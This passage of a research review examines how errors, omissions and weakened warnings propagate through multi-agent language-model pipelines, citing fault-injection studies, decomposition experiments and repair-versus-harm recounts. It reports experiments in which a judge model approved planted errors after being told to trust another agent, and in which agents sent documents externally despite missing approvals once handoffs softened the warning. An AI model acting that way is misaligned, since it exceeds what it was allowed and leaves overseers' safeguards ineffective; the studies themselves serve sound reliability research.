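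The third gate's escape rate of 89.3% is misleading as well. Only 24.6% of the planted errors were still in the text by then, so the gate could hardly have caught more than that. Dividing each gate's catches by the share of errors still present in the text it examined gives detection rates of about 78%, 74% and 43%. Errors do become harder to catch, but detection falls far less steeply than it appears to from the escape rates, which Singh and Pawar use to conclude that an error embedded in prose is almost impossible to recover.

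Their advice to put resources into the first gate before any other is reasonable, since nearly every error is still present at that point. But the later gates may still have been useful. After the first gate, the analyst's text contained 70.2% of the errors, compared with 92.2% in the unchecked pipeline, a difference of 22 points. After the second, the difference was 41 points. Repeating a correction may have helped even where the second gate found nothing new. The experiment did not include a run with only the first gate, which would settle the question.

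### Repeating a wrong value without believing it

Experimenters have to recognize an error downstream to say that it survived, and this is easy to get wrong. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) withdrew an earlier finding for this reason. Three agents planned a trip, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. When every agent could read the others' output, the share of facts that a judge model marked as contradicted rose from 0.289 to 0.554, which looked like the error spreading among the agents.

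But the judge had counted every mention of a wrong value as a mistake, even when a planner was pointing out a conflict between the booking record and the task. Rodrigues had three other models separate the outputs that asserted a wrong value from those that attributed it to another agent or source. The increase then disappeared, with a new difference of −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Of 50 outputs by teammates that had read the false destination, 49 attributed it to another agent or source and none asserted it.

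No human has yet validated those labels, and some later runs showed a small increase in asserted errors. The agents also had instructions to point out discrepancies, which many pipelines don't give. Even so, searching reports for a planted value can miscount errors in many pipelines. An explainer that writes "the parser reported 210 degrees, but the program sets 240" has caught an error, but a search for the number 210 would count it as a failure. In the snowball study, this risk is greatest in the gated reports, because the agents writing them had received notes about the wrong figures.

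### A chain in which errors decline

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the snowball study. The researchers had chains of two or three agents write and revise answers on ten subjects, such as vaccines and black holes, and scored each answer for hallucination from 0 to 1. In the three-agent chains, the score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. The researchers list runs with planted errors among their experiments but report no separate results for those runs, so these figures describe errors the models made on their own.

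The fall in the hallucination score exaggerates the improvement. Factual accuracy, measured separately, also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769, and a single agent working alone reached 0.792. The hallucination score depends partly on how closely each claim resembles a list of reference facts, so an agent can lower it by removing true details that the list omits. When the researchers followed individual claims from one agent to the next, they classed 35.2% as corrected and 19.4% as weakened, but 11.4% as deleted and 3.8% as overcorrected, meaning the next agent spoiled or needlessly removed a correct claim. Only 7.3% were false claims that grew worse.

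The order of the models is another complication. In the main experiment, GPT-5.3 appears to have always gone first and Llama-3-70B last, since Llama's average score matches the average for the third position to six decimal places. A low final score might so reflect Llama's writing style rather than the benefit of two revisions. Further runs in other orders suggest that both matter. GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 or 0.338 in last place, lower than its 0.42 in first place but higher than Llama's 0.263 or 0.271 in last place.

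The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because their agents had different information. Every agent in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains received the original question and all earlier answers, and the questions covered subjects that language models handle well. A reviser could therefore recognize a false statement about photosynthesis from its training. Singh and Pawar's analyst had no independent information about the figure it was given. Even so, two-fifths of their planted errors disappeared without any check, so errors did not simply accumulate in either study. A detector that reads only log templates is closer to the analyst's situation.

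### Faulty agents and alternative routes

A third group of studies measures whether the whole task still succeeds, without following each error. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent faulty in each of six systems. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes or altered its messages directly. The systems used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, both now old models, for programming, arithmetic, translation and text evaluation.

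Average performance fell by 23.7 points in linear systems, where messages travel one way, by 10.5 in flat ones, where agents exchange messages as equals, and by 5.5 in hierarchical ones, where a leading agent considers the work of several others. This ranking is less certain than it appears because one of the two linear systems and one of the two flat systems handled only programming, the task most sensitive to errors, whereas both hierarchical systems handled all four tasks. On programming alone, with GPT-3.5 and altered messages, hierarchical systems still lost the least, about 16 points on average, but linear and flat systems lost similar amounts, about 29 and 32 points.

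The type of error also mattered. Self-collaboration, a linear system, used an outside program to run its agents' code. Syntax errors barely affected it, lowering its score from 76.2% to 75.6%, but errors that left the code well formed but wrong lowered it to 40.9%. A gate that tests only the format of a parser's output would likewise miss content that is well formed but wrong. Some planted errors improved results, because an obvious bug could prompt another agent to ask for a revision that also fixed an older bug. A fall in task success is thus the net effect of the damage an error does and the extra scrutiny it prompts, and a crude error may do less harm than a subtle one.

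*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, and 15 types of fault. Its *robustness score* is the share of the tasks a system solves without a fault that it still solves when the fault is planted. In MetaGPT, a linear system for writing software, the score after a planted hallucination was 45% with GPT-5 and 23% with DeepSeek-V3. Duplicated and misdirected messages did almost no harm, because ordinary code filtered them out.

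Linear systems again did worst. When the fault was a plan that could not be carried out, MetaGPT's score fell as low as 44%, while Table-Critic, in which a judge can send an answer back for revision, stayed above 89%. Jia and colleagues credit the revision loop. But the systems differed in task as well as structure, since MetaGPT wrote programs and Table-Critic answered questions about tables. Each result also comes from a single attempt per task.

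In a better-controlled experiment, Jia and colleagues told the judge in Table-Critic to trust the answering agent unconditionally, then put errors into that agent's reasoning. The robustness score was 70.6% with DeepSeek and 6.3% with GPT-5, the stronger model, because GPT-5 followed the instruction and approved the errors, while DeepSeek often ignored it. A pipeline developer might write a milder version of this instruction in good faith, by telling a detector that the parsed data are correct. The experiment suggests that such a prompt could be more dangerous with a more capable model.

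Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about hierarchy in *When Messages Go Wrong*, the largest study in the group. They disrupted the delivery or content of messages in more than 29,000 runs. Under these faults, the flat arrangement completed 53.0% of tasks, the sequential one 3.3% and the hierarchical one 3.2%.

The conflict with Huang and colleagues probably arises because the two papers use "hierarchical" differently. In Huang and colleagues' systems, the leading agent sees several versions of the same answer, so one faulty version doesn't necessarily decide the result. Zhou and colleagues found that most of the flat arrangement's advantage came at one step, where one agent hands evidence to the agent that verifies or decides. When that message never arrived, the flat system's success rate was more than 66 percentage points above the others', because the evidence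 could reach the decision by another route. At the two earlier steps they disrupted, the arrangements differed by less than one percentage point. Changing the model rescued 0.2% to 4.5% of the failures, while changing to the flat arrangement rescued 19.3% to 27.0%.

On this evidence, a second, unaffected path to the information protects a system, however its agents are connected. Jia and colleagues found the same when they deleted essential details from messages. Although MetaGPT's agents work in sequence, it kept a score above 90% because they can look up earlier messages in a shared pool, which a parsing pipeline without re-grounding has no equivalent for.

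Zhou and colleagues also measured how often failures gave no immediate signal. The share was 20.7% among failures with complete records and 76.2% when part of a message's content was missing. A message that has lost a required piece of evidence, such as "Machine check *", can still be readable, so the next agent accepts it.

### Planted errors and natural ones

These experiments establish cause better than any other evidence about pipelines but, like REPA's scores, they don't measure how often a stage makes the error on its own. Singh and Pawar's experiment is equally compatible with a researcher agent that misreads one figure in 100 and one that misreads ten in 100. If natural errors survived at the same 60.7% rate as the planted ones, the first agent would leave about 0.6% of figures wrong in the final report and the second about 6%.

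Natural errors may not survive at that rate, because they differ from planted ones. Singh and Pawar chose their figures at random and changed most of them by at least 15%. They did not test changes below 5%, and their gates, which tolerated differences of 2%, would have missed the smallest. A parser's mistakes are systematic. Drain misfiled every "machine check" message in the same way, so sampling a few correct-looking templates from elsewhere in the log would not reveal the problem. Natural errors may also cluster in unusual cases that are difficult for the detector for other reasons. Stages that use the same language model also tend to make the same mistakes, but they are less likely to share an error that a script introduced by changing a number.

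Planted errors also usually bypass the agent's chance to correct its own mistakes. *MASIF* (2026) classifies errors that arose unprompted within multi-agent runs. The most common were failed uses of a tool (24.5%) and wrong actions (23.0%), neither of which resembles a false figure in a message. The agent that made the error corrected it in 20.3% of cases and worked around it in another 14.3%. A different agent of equal rank repaired it in only 1.4%. An experimenter who alters a message after the agent has sent it prevents that agent from correcting the error or working around it, and so may overstate how many mistakes get through. The experiment could also understate that number, because a natural error that leaves an agent has already escaped that agent's notice and may be harder to see than a planted one.

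One remedy is to plant errors that a system has actually made. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* suggests replaying failures from earlier trials, which keeps the experiment controlled. A log team could save its parser's bad templates, insert them into otherwise correct runs and observe how the detector and explainer respond. The collection would still contain only mistakes that somebody had noticed, and would be most likely to lack silent errors.

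## Experiments that change what one stage tells the next

A handoff can ruin a result even if everything in it is true, because it may leave out something a later stage needs. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) counted such omissions in a system where one agent collects requirements and delegates the programming to others. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the first agent had the name of a required data field but never passed it on. The true share is probably higher, because the count excluded details that arrived only after the programming agent had written its code. Most of the affected builds were for compliance review. Among compliance-review builds, those with omissions scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the rest. Harder tasks could cause both more omissions and lower scores, so testing whether omissions lower scores requires an experiment that changes only the handoff.

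### The decomposition tax

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, ran the same pipelines in two versions. In the *strict* version, each stage after the first receives only the previous stage's output. In the *full* version, every stage also receives the original problem, so the whole pipeline is re-grounded. The model, stages, prompts and limit on output length stay the same. The *decomposition tax* is the difference in accuracy:

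tax = accuracy(full) − accuracy(strict)

The researchers tested 21 open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) with 1 to 24 billion parameters. They used arithmetic word problems from GSM-Hard and competition-style mathematics problems from MATH-500. Each comparison used the same 200 problems in both versions. In the main four-stage pipeline, the first stage lists the quantities and the question, a later stage turns them into arithmetic expressions, and the last stage gives the answer in a fixed format.

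The largest difference between the strict and re-grounded pipelines was 40.5 percentage points, on MATH-500, where Google's gemma-3-12B solved 15.0% of the problems in the strict version and 55.5% in the re-grounded one. It solved 79.5% in a single call, 24 points more than in the re-grounded pipeline. In comparisons where a single call beat the strict pipeline by more than five points, re-grounding recovered a median of 63% of the gap. But the re-grounded four-stage pipeline beat the single call in only 17 of 104 comparisons.

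Of the 20 models compared on the four-stage pipeline, 17 had a statistically significant loss on MATH-500 and 16 had one on GSM-Hard, though few lost as much as gemma-3-12B.

Re-grounding also makes prompts longer, which might have helped by itself. To check, Bu and colleagues blanked out all, or all but one, of the problem's words and kept its layout and word count. Accuracy changed by −1.0, −0.5 and −1.0 points on the three models given this placebo, so length alone did not help. They ran this test only on GSM-Hard, though, and the largest taxes were on MATH-500. Excerpts of the problem were also poor substitutes for the whole. Showing half of its words recovered almost nothing, and showing three-quarters recovered 15% to 40% of the tax.

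The tax measures the effect of other errors as well as omissions. If an early stage miscopies a number, for example, a re-grounded stage can detect the mistake, and the resulting gain counts towards the tax. Experiments that change what a stage has to include give better evidence about omissions.

### What the handoff keeps

Suppose that, in a word problem, a tank holds 40 liters more than a barrel and together they hold 100. A stage that must list the quantities and the question might output "40 liters; 100 liters; how much does the barrel hold?" The list is accurate but omits how the quantities are related, so the next stage cannot determine from it whether the answer is 30 or 60.

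Bu and colleagues call a handoff *condensing* if the instructions ask only for the quantities and the question, and *preserving* if they also ask for the relationships or for a restatement of the problem. In the main tests, the average tax was 15.2 points for pipelines that began with a condensing handoff and 3.9 for those that began with a preserving one. The condensing stages also wrote lists while the preserving ones wrote prose, so the researchers varied content and form separately in a three-stage pipeline. For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, the tax in percentage points was:

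| Content of the handoff | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

Adding a few words to one prompt, to ask for "every relationship stated between them", reduced the penalty for using a list from 36.5 points to 7.0. The change lowered the penalty for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of four on GSM-Hard.

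The evidence for prose is weaker. Writing prose instead of a list lowered the tax for seven of the nine models on MATH-500, but made little difference for three of the four models tested on GSM-Hard. Prose is also harder for a program to check, so abandoning structured output to avoid omissions may lose one of the main benefits of separate stages.

Some of the 36.5 points may reflect instructions that suited the problems poorly. When the researchers removed the mathematical vocabulary from the three-stage prompts, the penalty for condensed lists fell by 11.5 to 35 points for each of the seven models that had shown a penalty. Many mathematics problems cannot be reduced to "numerical quantities", and a stage that follows such an instruction literally will discard a lot of information. But in the four-stage pipeline, the penalty remained after similar rewording for four of five models.

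### Where re-grounding helps

Bu and colleagues tested the effect of re-grounding different stages, meaning showing them the original problem, in a three-stage pipeline with a preserving handoff followed by a condensing one. For all seven models on both benchmarks, re-grounding the stage after the condensing handoff worked better than re-grounding the stage before it, even though the later stage depends on the earlier one. With gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, re-grounding only the later stage recovered 23.5 of the 25 points that re-grounding the whole pipeline recovered. Re-grounding only the earlier stage lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, and every other model also lost accuracy on MATH-500. The earlier stage already had a reasonable restatement of the problem, and anything it gained from the original still had to pass through the condensing handoff.

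The later stage may have benefited more because it also did the solving, but a stage's position relative to the loss matters too. When the researchers reversed the order of the handoffs, so that the middle stage came after the loss, re-grounding that stage helped all seven models on MATH-500, even though it did not do the solving.

Predicting which stage would lose the most proved harder. Bu and colleagues proposed that a stage would lose performance if its instructions told it to output only an expression, but not if it was free to reason. They recorded predictions for two new pipelines before running them, and the predictions failed. In a pipeline with both kinds of stage, re-grounding gemma-3-12B recovered 46 points at the stage that was free to reason and only 9 at the restricted one. The other three models showed the same order, although the difference was negligible for one. A stage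 that does more of the reasoning may benefit more from the missing text, but the experiment cannot separate that explanation from others. To find out which stage loses the most, builders would have to re-ground one stage at a time and measure the effect.

Newer models still pay the tax. The three newest in the study gave these results on MATH-500:

| Model | Strict pipeline | Full pipeline | Single call |
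|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-12B | 45.0% | 82.0% | 86.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5% | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 55.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

Their average tax was 23.2 points, compared with 33.8 for three older models. All of these models are small, and the study does not show how much the strongest commercial models would lose. A stronger model might write more complete handoffs, but it could not recover a fact that is missing from the message and cannot be inferred from anything else.

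### From mathematics to a log parser

Both benchmarks are mathematical, so applying these results to fault detection is an inference. The tax may well be smaller on other tasks. It was smaller on a task about the last letters of words than on MATH-500 in all four comparisons, though these covered only two models. Bu and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Radhakrishnan and colleagues in which answering subquestions in isolation lowered accuracy on question-answering tasks by 3.8 points, but that study also changed the structure of the calls.

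The mechanism should still apply to a parser with a *fixed schema*, a set list of fields that it fills in for every input. Such a parser condenses by design. In Bu and colleagues' trial of a multiple-choice exam, the condensing stage even discarded the answer options, so the last stage could not know which letter to give. The following invented examples show similar losses in a log parser:

| Raw log | Structured record | What the detector cannot know |
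|---|---|---|
| copied 310 of 4,812 files | copied * of * files | Whether the backup is complete |
| job 17 started; job 18 finished | job * started; job * finished | Whether job 17 ever finished |
| disk check skipped | disk errors: (blank) | Whether the disk is sound or nobody checked it |

Every record is accurate and would pass a gate that tested its format. Adding a separate list of removed numbers would not fully solve the problem in the second row, because the detector also needs the link between each number and its message, which a preserving parser would keep. The blank field in the third row needs separate values for "no errors found" and "not checked".

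A real diagnostic system lost information in much the same way. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) studied an agent that looks for faults in records of a Linux system's activity. The software that passed tool results to the model cut long ones at a fixed number of characters, so whether a field reached the model depended on its position in the text. When results were cut, the list that could identify faults in already running containers (isolated environments for running programs) reached the model in 4.7% of calls, while a neighboring list of newly started processes reached it in 99.3%. The agent also scored lower on faults in running containers (0 to 24 out of 60) than on faults that started a new process (40 to 55).

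Sehgal and colleagues do not conclude that the cut caused the whole difference. When they reintroduced it in a controlled experiment, the agent still identified the faulty process in 15 of 15 runs, compared with 14 of 15 without the cut, though it needed a median of 68 tool calls instead of 53. The process was so active that it also appeared in other results. In a record from a larger system, where the faulty container did not stand out, the agent succeeded in three of six runs with complete results and in none of five with the cut. These are too few runs to settle the matter. But a detector that receives one structured record and has no tools cannot search elsewhere, so it would probably perform more like the agent in the second test.

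The same research found that 98 of 554 helper agents passed on no findings, and that the next phase treated this as "nothing found". Ordinary traces may not reveal such losses. If a trace stores only what the model received, a reader cannot see what the software removed beforehand.

Re-grounding would restore the missing information but use more tokens (the units of text that models process). Bu and colleagues' full pipelines used a median of 1.17 times as many tokens as the strict ones, but mathematics problems are short. Suppose a log contains 20,000 tokens and its structured version 2,000. Leaving aside instructions and verdicts, the parser reads 20,000 tokens and the detector and explainer read 2,000 each, for a total of 24,000. Also giving the detector the raw log raises the total to 44,000, or 1.8 times as much, and giving it to the explainer as well raises the total to 64,000.

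Retrieving raw lines only for suspicious records would require fewer retrievals, but it would not help with "copied * of * files", because nothing in that record looks suspicious. Another drawback of re-grounding is that the handoff no longer includes everything the detector used. When a re-grounded detector, such as the judge in the printer system, gives a correct verdict after a bad parse, a reader cannot tell from the handoff whether the detector noticed the mistake or ignored the parsed data.

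### When a tentative finding becomes a fact

Fixed fields can also hide the parser's uncertainty. If a printer program sets the nozzle temperature twice and the parser is unsure which setting applies, it must still put one number in the field. The detector then receives the same record as if the parser had been certain. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a clean format makes a doubtful decision look validated.

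*Lost in Communication* tested whether a measure of uncertainty carries over when one agent relays another's answer. The researchers applied four standard measures to both agents, using three open-weight models. The two agents' scores were only weakly correlated, even when the relayed content was fixed. One possible reason is that an agent can be certain it has repeated an answer correctly without any reason to trust the answer. A builder who measures only the explainer's confidence may therefore learn little about the parser's confidence.

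Evidence about expressions of doubt is more mixed. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a news article through chains of 100 agents, each of which had to share the important parts with the next. Hedges had a half-life of one step, and the researchers report that the facts those hedges qualified often remained. But the article contained only two hedges, and its annotated claims disappeared just as quickly. Another experiment used ten texts that ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain. Tentative texts became more assertive and assertive ones less so, until all were near 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 10. This is a problem for anyone who uses a relayed text's wording to decide what to check.

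Shi and colleagues found that giving the downstream model an uncertainty signal reduced overconfidence in every model they tested. They would prefer to pass on part of the upstream model's internal state, because a single score does not show why that model is uncertain, but people could not read that state directly. A record such as "240 degrees; possibly 210, because the program sets both" would be easier to inspect, but the parser would have to recognize and describe its own uncertainty.

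A warning can lose its force even if the next stage still mentions it. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer agent identified a missing approval that should stop an action, such as sending a document outside the company. A handoff then went to an agent that chose what to do. These roles differ from detection and explanation, but the later agent still depends on an earlier agent's account of a problem. In one example, the handoff mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality, and the last agent asked to send the document.

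The restriction survived every time the handoff stated it directly. After a simulated series of summaries, 97.2% of handoffs had weakened or lost it, compared with 27.8% when the summaries kept a fixed structure. Here a schema protected information because it had fields for the order to stop, the missing condition, the person responsible and the safe alternative. These percentages don't estimate how often ordinary pipelines lose warnings, because the tasks were synthetic, some conditions deliberately encouraged the agents to play down the problem, and the last agent was instructed not to treat caveats as reasons to stop.

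Sun and colleagues also tried two kinds of repair on the same set of mostly damaged handoffs. Restoring all four fields raised the share of runs in which the last agent recognized the restriction from 6.2% to 99.2%, and reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. Telling the agent to check for authorization reduced forbidden actions to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the handoffs remained damaged. An evaluation of final actions alone would show almost no difference between the two repairs, but after the second, anyone who later relied on the record, including an explanation agent, would still find the weakened warning.

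### Inheriting an earlier assumption

Re-grounding works less well when the upstream output is complete but wrong. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty solutions to programming tasks from three benchmarks and asked five models to write tests that might expose the faults. A fault counted as detected only if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% when the models wrote the tests after the faulty code in the same conversation.

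A separate experiment with fresh prompts gave five models the task description, the faulty code or both. Adding the code to the description lowered detection by 9.1 to 18.2 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding the description to the code raised detection by only 1.9 points on average, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model. Prompts that asked the models to reason step by step or to verify their tests did not solve the problem.

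The tests written after reading the code often ran the faulty code. They seem to have missed the fault mainly because they specified the wrong expected result, although Konstantinou and colleagues did not examine this directly. A model that reads a program before deciding what the program should do may treat the program's mistake as correct behavior.

Seeing earlier work can help a later stage when that work is correct. *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) found that tests based on a task description and correct code detected the most bugs. Konstantinou and colleagues used only faulty programs, so they measured the harm of reading wrong output but not the benefit of reading correct output. To weigh that harm against the benefit, a builder would need to know how often the earlier stage is wrong.

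The contrast with the decomposition tax probably arises because the original input mainly filled gaps in Bu and colleagues' pipelines, whereas in test writing it contradicted a complete and plausible answer. Supplying the right information also doesn't guarantee that a model will use it, since *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) found that models sometimes struggled to use even messages that contained everything they needed.

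In a log pipeline, re-grounding might therefore help a detector that receives "machine check *", because the raw line contains the missing word. It might help less if the parser had written "routine machine check", since the detector could accept that interpretation even though the raw line says "interrupt". By analogy with tests written from the description alone, a safer design would have a separate call assess the raw line before it receives the parser's output, and then compare the two. This would require another call, and the two calls could still make the same mistake if they used the same model.

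## How often later agents repair or spoil earlier answers

Planting errors in a pipeline shows what a mistake does once it is there. To learn how often agents make and correct mistakes on their own, researchers give the pipeline questions with known answers and score the output of every stage. Scoring only the start and the end gives much less information. Reitich illustrates this with published results in which GPT-4's score on 200 arithmetic problems fell from 191 to 183 after it reviewed its own answers. Those scores are consistent with GPT-4 repairing any number of the 9 wrong answers, from none to all, and spoiling between 8 and 17 right ones.

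A parser and a detector cannot be scored on the same test, so the studies below use agents in other roles. Because most of these agents see the original question, the results apply more directly to a detector or reviewer that also sees the original input than to a strict pipeline, where later agents see only the parser's output.

### A planner, an executor and a critic

In Barrak's pipeline, a planner answers a multiple-choice question, an executor answers it again after seeing the planner's answer, and a critic sees both answers and gives the final one. Three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of Claude Sonnet) filled the roles in eight of the 27 possible combinations. The questions came from three benchmarks: 127 programming questions from PythonIO, 283 formal logic questions from LogiQA and 263 exam questions from AGIEval.

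An algorithm compares each agent's answer with the answer key and records repairs and harms. When the final answer is wrong, it blames one agent:

| Planner | Executor | Critic | Agent blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Wrong | Critic |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Critic |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Executor |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Planner |

Planners' error rates ranged from 0.79% (Gemini on PythonIO) to 40.49% (GPT-4o on AGIEval). Barrak concludes that the vast majority of unrecoverable failures begin with the planner.

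The AGIEval results do not establish that the planner's errors spread to later agents. The eight combinations gave 228 wrong final answers out of 2,104, and Barrak's counts imply that the algorithm attributed 198 to 209 of them to the planner. It does this only when all three agents are wrong. Because all three received the question, the planner may have misled the others, or the question may have been too hard for any of them. The algorithm therefore counts any question that no agent can answer, perhaps because the answer key is wrong, as a planner error. It also ignores whether the executor repeated the planner's wrong answer or chose a different one, although only repetition would suggest that the error had spread.

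A fairer test would also run the executor without the planner's answer and count how many of its errors disappeared. The all-Gemini pipeline got 17 AGIEval questions wrong, and Gemini alone got 20 wrong, so many of the pipeline's failures may be questions that Gemini cannot answer. The algorithm also needs an answer key, which a pipeline in daily use does not have, and finding the responsible agent from a trace is harder without one.

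### What made the "accountable" pipelines better

Barrak ran each combination in two versions. In the simple version, each agent passes its answer to the next. The "accountable" version also validates the answers, passes them in a consistent format and records them so that the algorithm can identify which agent caused an error. With Claude in all three roles, accuracy on PythonIO rose from 61.42% in the simple version to 97.64% in the accountable one. Barrak cites this 36-point gain as evidence that accountability is essential.

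Recording an answer cannot change it, so something else must have produced the gain. The new handoff format is an obvious candidate, but it cannot explain most of this particular gain if the planner was already more accurate, because a planner receives no handoff. These are the error rates of each model answering alone and as the planner in the accountable version:

| Model and role | AGIEval | PythonIO | LogiQA |
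|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 7.60% | 0.79% | 15.55% |
| Gemini as planner | 7.35% | 0.79% | 15.19% |
| Claude alone | 41.80% | 46.46% | 20.49% |
| Claude as planner | 13.43% | 3.94% | 22.03% |
| GPT-4o alone | 56.30% | 30.71% | 32.51% |
| GPT-4o as planner | 40.49% | 11.02% | 28.62% |

The model receives only the question in both roles, yet Claude's error rate on PythonIO fell from 46% to 4%. The prompt, the required answer format or the way a program read the answer probably changed. The model itself may also have changed, since Barrak calls it Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one place and Claude Sonnet 4 in another. Barrak gives no planner scores for the simple pipelines, so the size of each effect is unknown, but Claude as planner was already 96% correct before any other agent received its answer.

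When Gemini was the planner, the accountable version's gain over the simple pipeline came from the later stages. Gemini answers almost every PythonIO question correctly, but the simple pipeline that passed its answers to Claude and then GPT-4o scored only 71.65%. The simple pipelines' scores depended largely on the last model. All three that ended with Gemini scored 99.21%, the three that ended with GPT-4o scored 72% to 73%, and the two that ended with Claude scored 61% to 64%. The last agent seems to have answered each question from scratch and often replaced a right answer with its own wrong one. The accountable version largely prevented this, but the study does not show whether the format, the validation or the prompts were responsible.

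Barrak also reports that simple pipelines fall below a competent single model, but this result depends on using Gemini as the single model. Three GPT-4o agents in a simple pipeline beat GPT-4o alone on every benchmark, and three Claude agents matched or beat Claude alone.

For a builder, the best single call is the comparison that matters. Barrak recommends Gemini as planner, Claude as executor and GPT-4o as critic. That pipeline tied with Gemini alone on AGIEval and PythonIO and did slightly worse on LogiQA, with 83.75% against 84.45%. No accountable pipeline beat Gemini by more than three questions on any benchmark. (For one of them, Gemini–Gemini–GPT-4o on LogiQA, the paper gives 82.28% in a table and 85.51% in the text. Only the second figure corresponds to a whole number of the 283 questions.)

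Barrak estimates that the accountable pipelines cost two to three times as much as single models and took 20 to 25 seconds in heavier settings, compared with about 2 seconds in lightweight ones. Gemini, the best single model, took 11 to 15 seconds alone, so the heavier pipelines took roughly twice as long.

### Recounting the repairs

Barrak reports these repair and harm rates:

| Model | Repairs as executor | Harms as executor | Repairs as critic | Harms as critic |
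|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.27% | 0.25% | 2.66% | 0.25% |
| Claude | 10.01% | 0.25% | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | 2.28% | 1.33% | 5.20% | 0.89% |

The table's percentages match shares of all AGIEval answers, right and wrong, although the paper describes them as covering all experiments. Claude's 10.01% therefore appears to be a share of all the answers it handled, not of the wrong ones it received. Claude was the executor in three combinations, which makes 789 answers, and 79 repairs out of 789 is 10.01%. If the whole table is converted this way, executors repaired 101 answers and spoiled 11, and critics repaired 78 and spoiled 19. Subtracting the repairs from the planners' 377 errors and adding the spoiled answers gives 228, exactly the number of wrong final answers that the pipelines' accuracy implies.

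The rates look much better when repairs are measured as a share of the wrong answers an agent received, and spoiled answers as a share of the right ones. Executors repaired 26.8% of the 377 wrong answers they received and spoiled 0.6% of the 1,727 right ones. Critics repaired 27.2% of 287 wrong answers and spoiled 1.0% of 1,817 right ones. Accuracy rose from 82.1% after the planner to 86.4% after the executor and 89.2% after the critic. When accuracy is 82.1%, an extra stage raises it if the stage's repair rate is more than 4.6 times its harm rate. The executors' repair rate was about 42 times their harm rate.

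The recount also weakens Barrak's conclusion that Gemini is a poor corrector. As executor, Gemini never followed GPT-4o, the least accurate planner, so it had fewer errors to repair. If each planner's errors were spread evenly over its combinations, Claude received about 161 wrong answers and repaired 49% of them, Gemini received 74 and repaired 14%, and GPT-4o received 142 and repaired 8%. Claude is still the best executor, but Gemini now ranks above GPT-4o. Gemini was also reviewing its own answers in two of its three combinations, which is a poor test of a corrector because a model tends to repeat its own errors.

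### Changing an answer without correcting it

Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, separate whether an agent changes an answer from whether the replacement is right. An agent that leaves an answer alone either preserves a right one ("boundary") or passes on a wrong one ("inherit-propagate"). An agent that changes a wrong answer either corrects it ("detect-correct") or replaces it with another wrong one ("detect-miscorrect"). They treat changing a right answer to a wrong one as rare and count it under detect-miscorrect. "Detection" here means only that the answer changed, so it includes accidents such as rewriting 12π as 37.7.

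The experiments used debate and self-correction, not a pipeline with separate jobs. In the debates, three copies of a model answered a question and revised their answers over several rounds after seeing one another's. In self-correction, one model reviewed its own answer. The questions came from GSM8K (school arithmetic), a hard subset of MATH-500, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and AIME, a mathematics competition. The debate results were:

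| Model and benchmark | Answers changed per round | Changes that ended wrong | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 11.9% | 93.7% | 42.0% → 33.0% |
| gpt-4.1-nano, MATH-500 | 13.4% | 80.3% | 67.4% → 66.2% |
| gpt-4.1, MATH-500 | 9.2% | 78.7% | 75.9% → 74.9% |
| gpt-4.1, GPQA | 8.4% | 66.9% | 66.4% → 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, MATH-500 | 3.1% | 73.1% | 80.2% → 80.6% |
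| Gemini 2.5 Flash, MATH-500 | 1.3% | 64.4% | 79.4% → 81.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPQA | 1.7% | 53.5% | 68.6% → 74.1% |
| gpt-4.1, AIME | 21.0% | 84.2% | 36.7% → 45.2% |

Across 14 sets of runs, including self-correction, between 53% and 94% of changed answers ended up wrong. Nilayam and colleagues conclude that adding agents or rounds cannot improve accuracy unless this share falls.

Accuracy can rise even when most changed answers end up wrong, as the last row of the table shows. On AIME, gpt-4.1 changed its answers most often and 84% of the changes ended wrong, yet accuracy rose by 8.5 points, more than in any other debate. Replacing one wrong answer with another does not lower accuracy. If agents change 100 wrong answers and 84 of the replacements are also wrong, there are still 16 more right answers than before. The recursion for repair and harm does not include changes from one wrong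 answer to another. Nilayam and colleagues suggest that majority voting explains the gain, but their accuracy figures are consistent with scores for individual answers (45.19% is 244 of 540), so the gain probably came from agents adopting better answers from one another.

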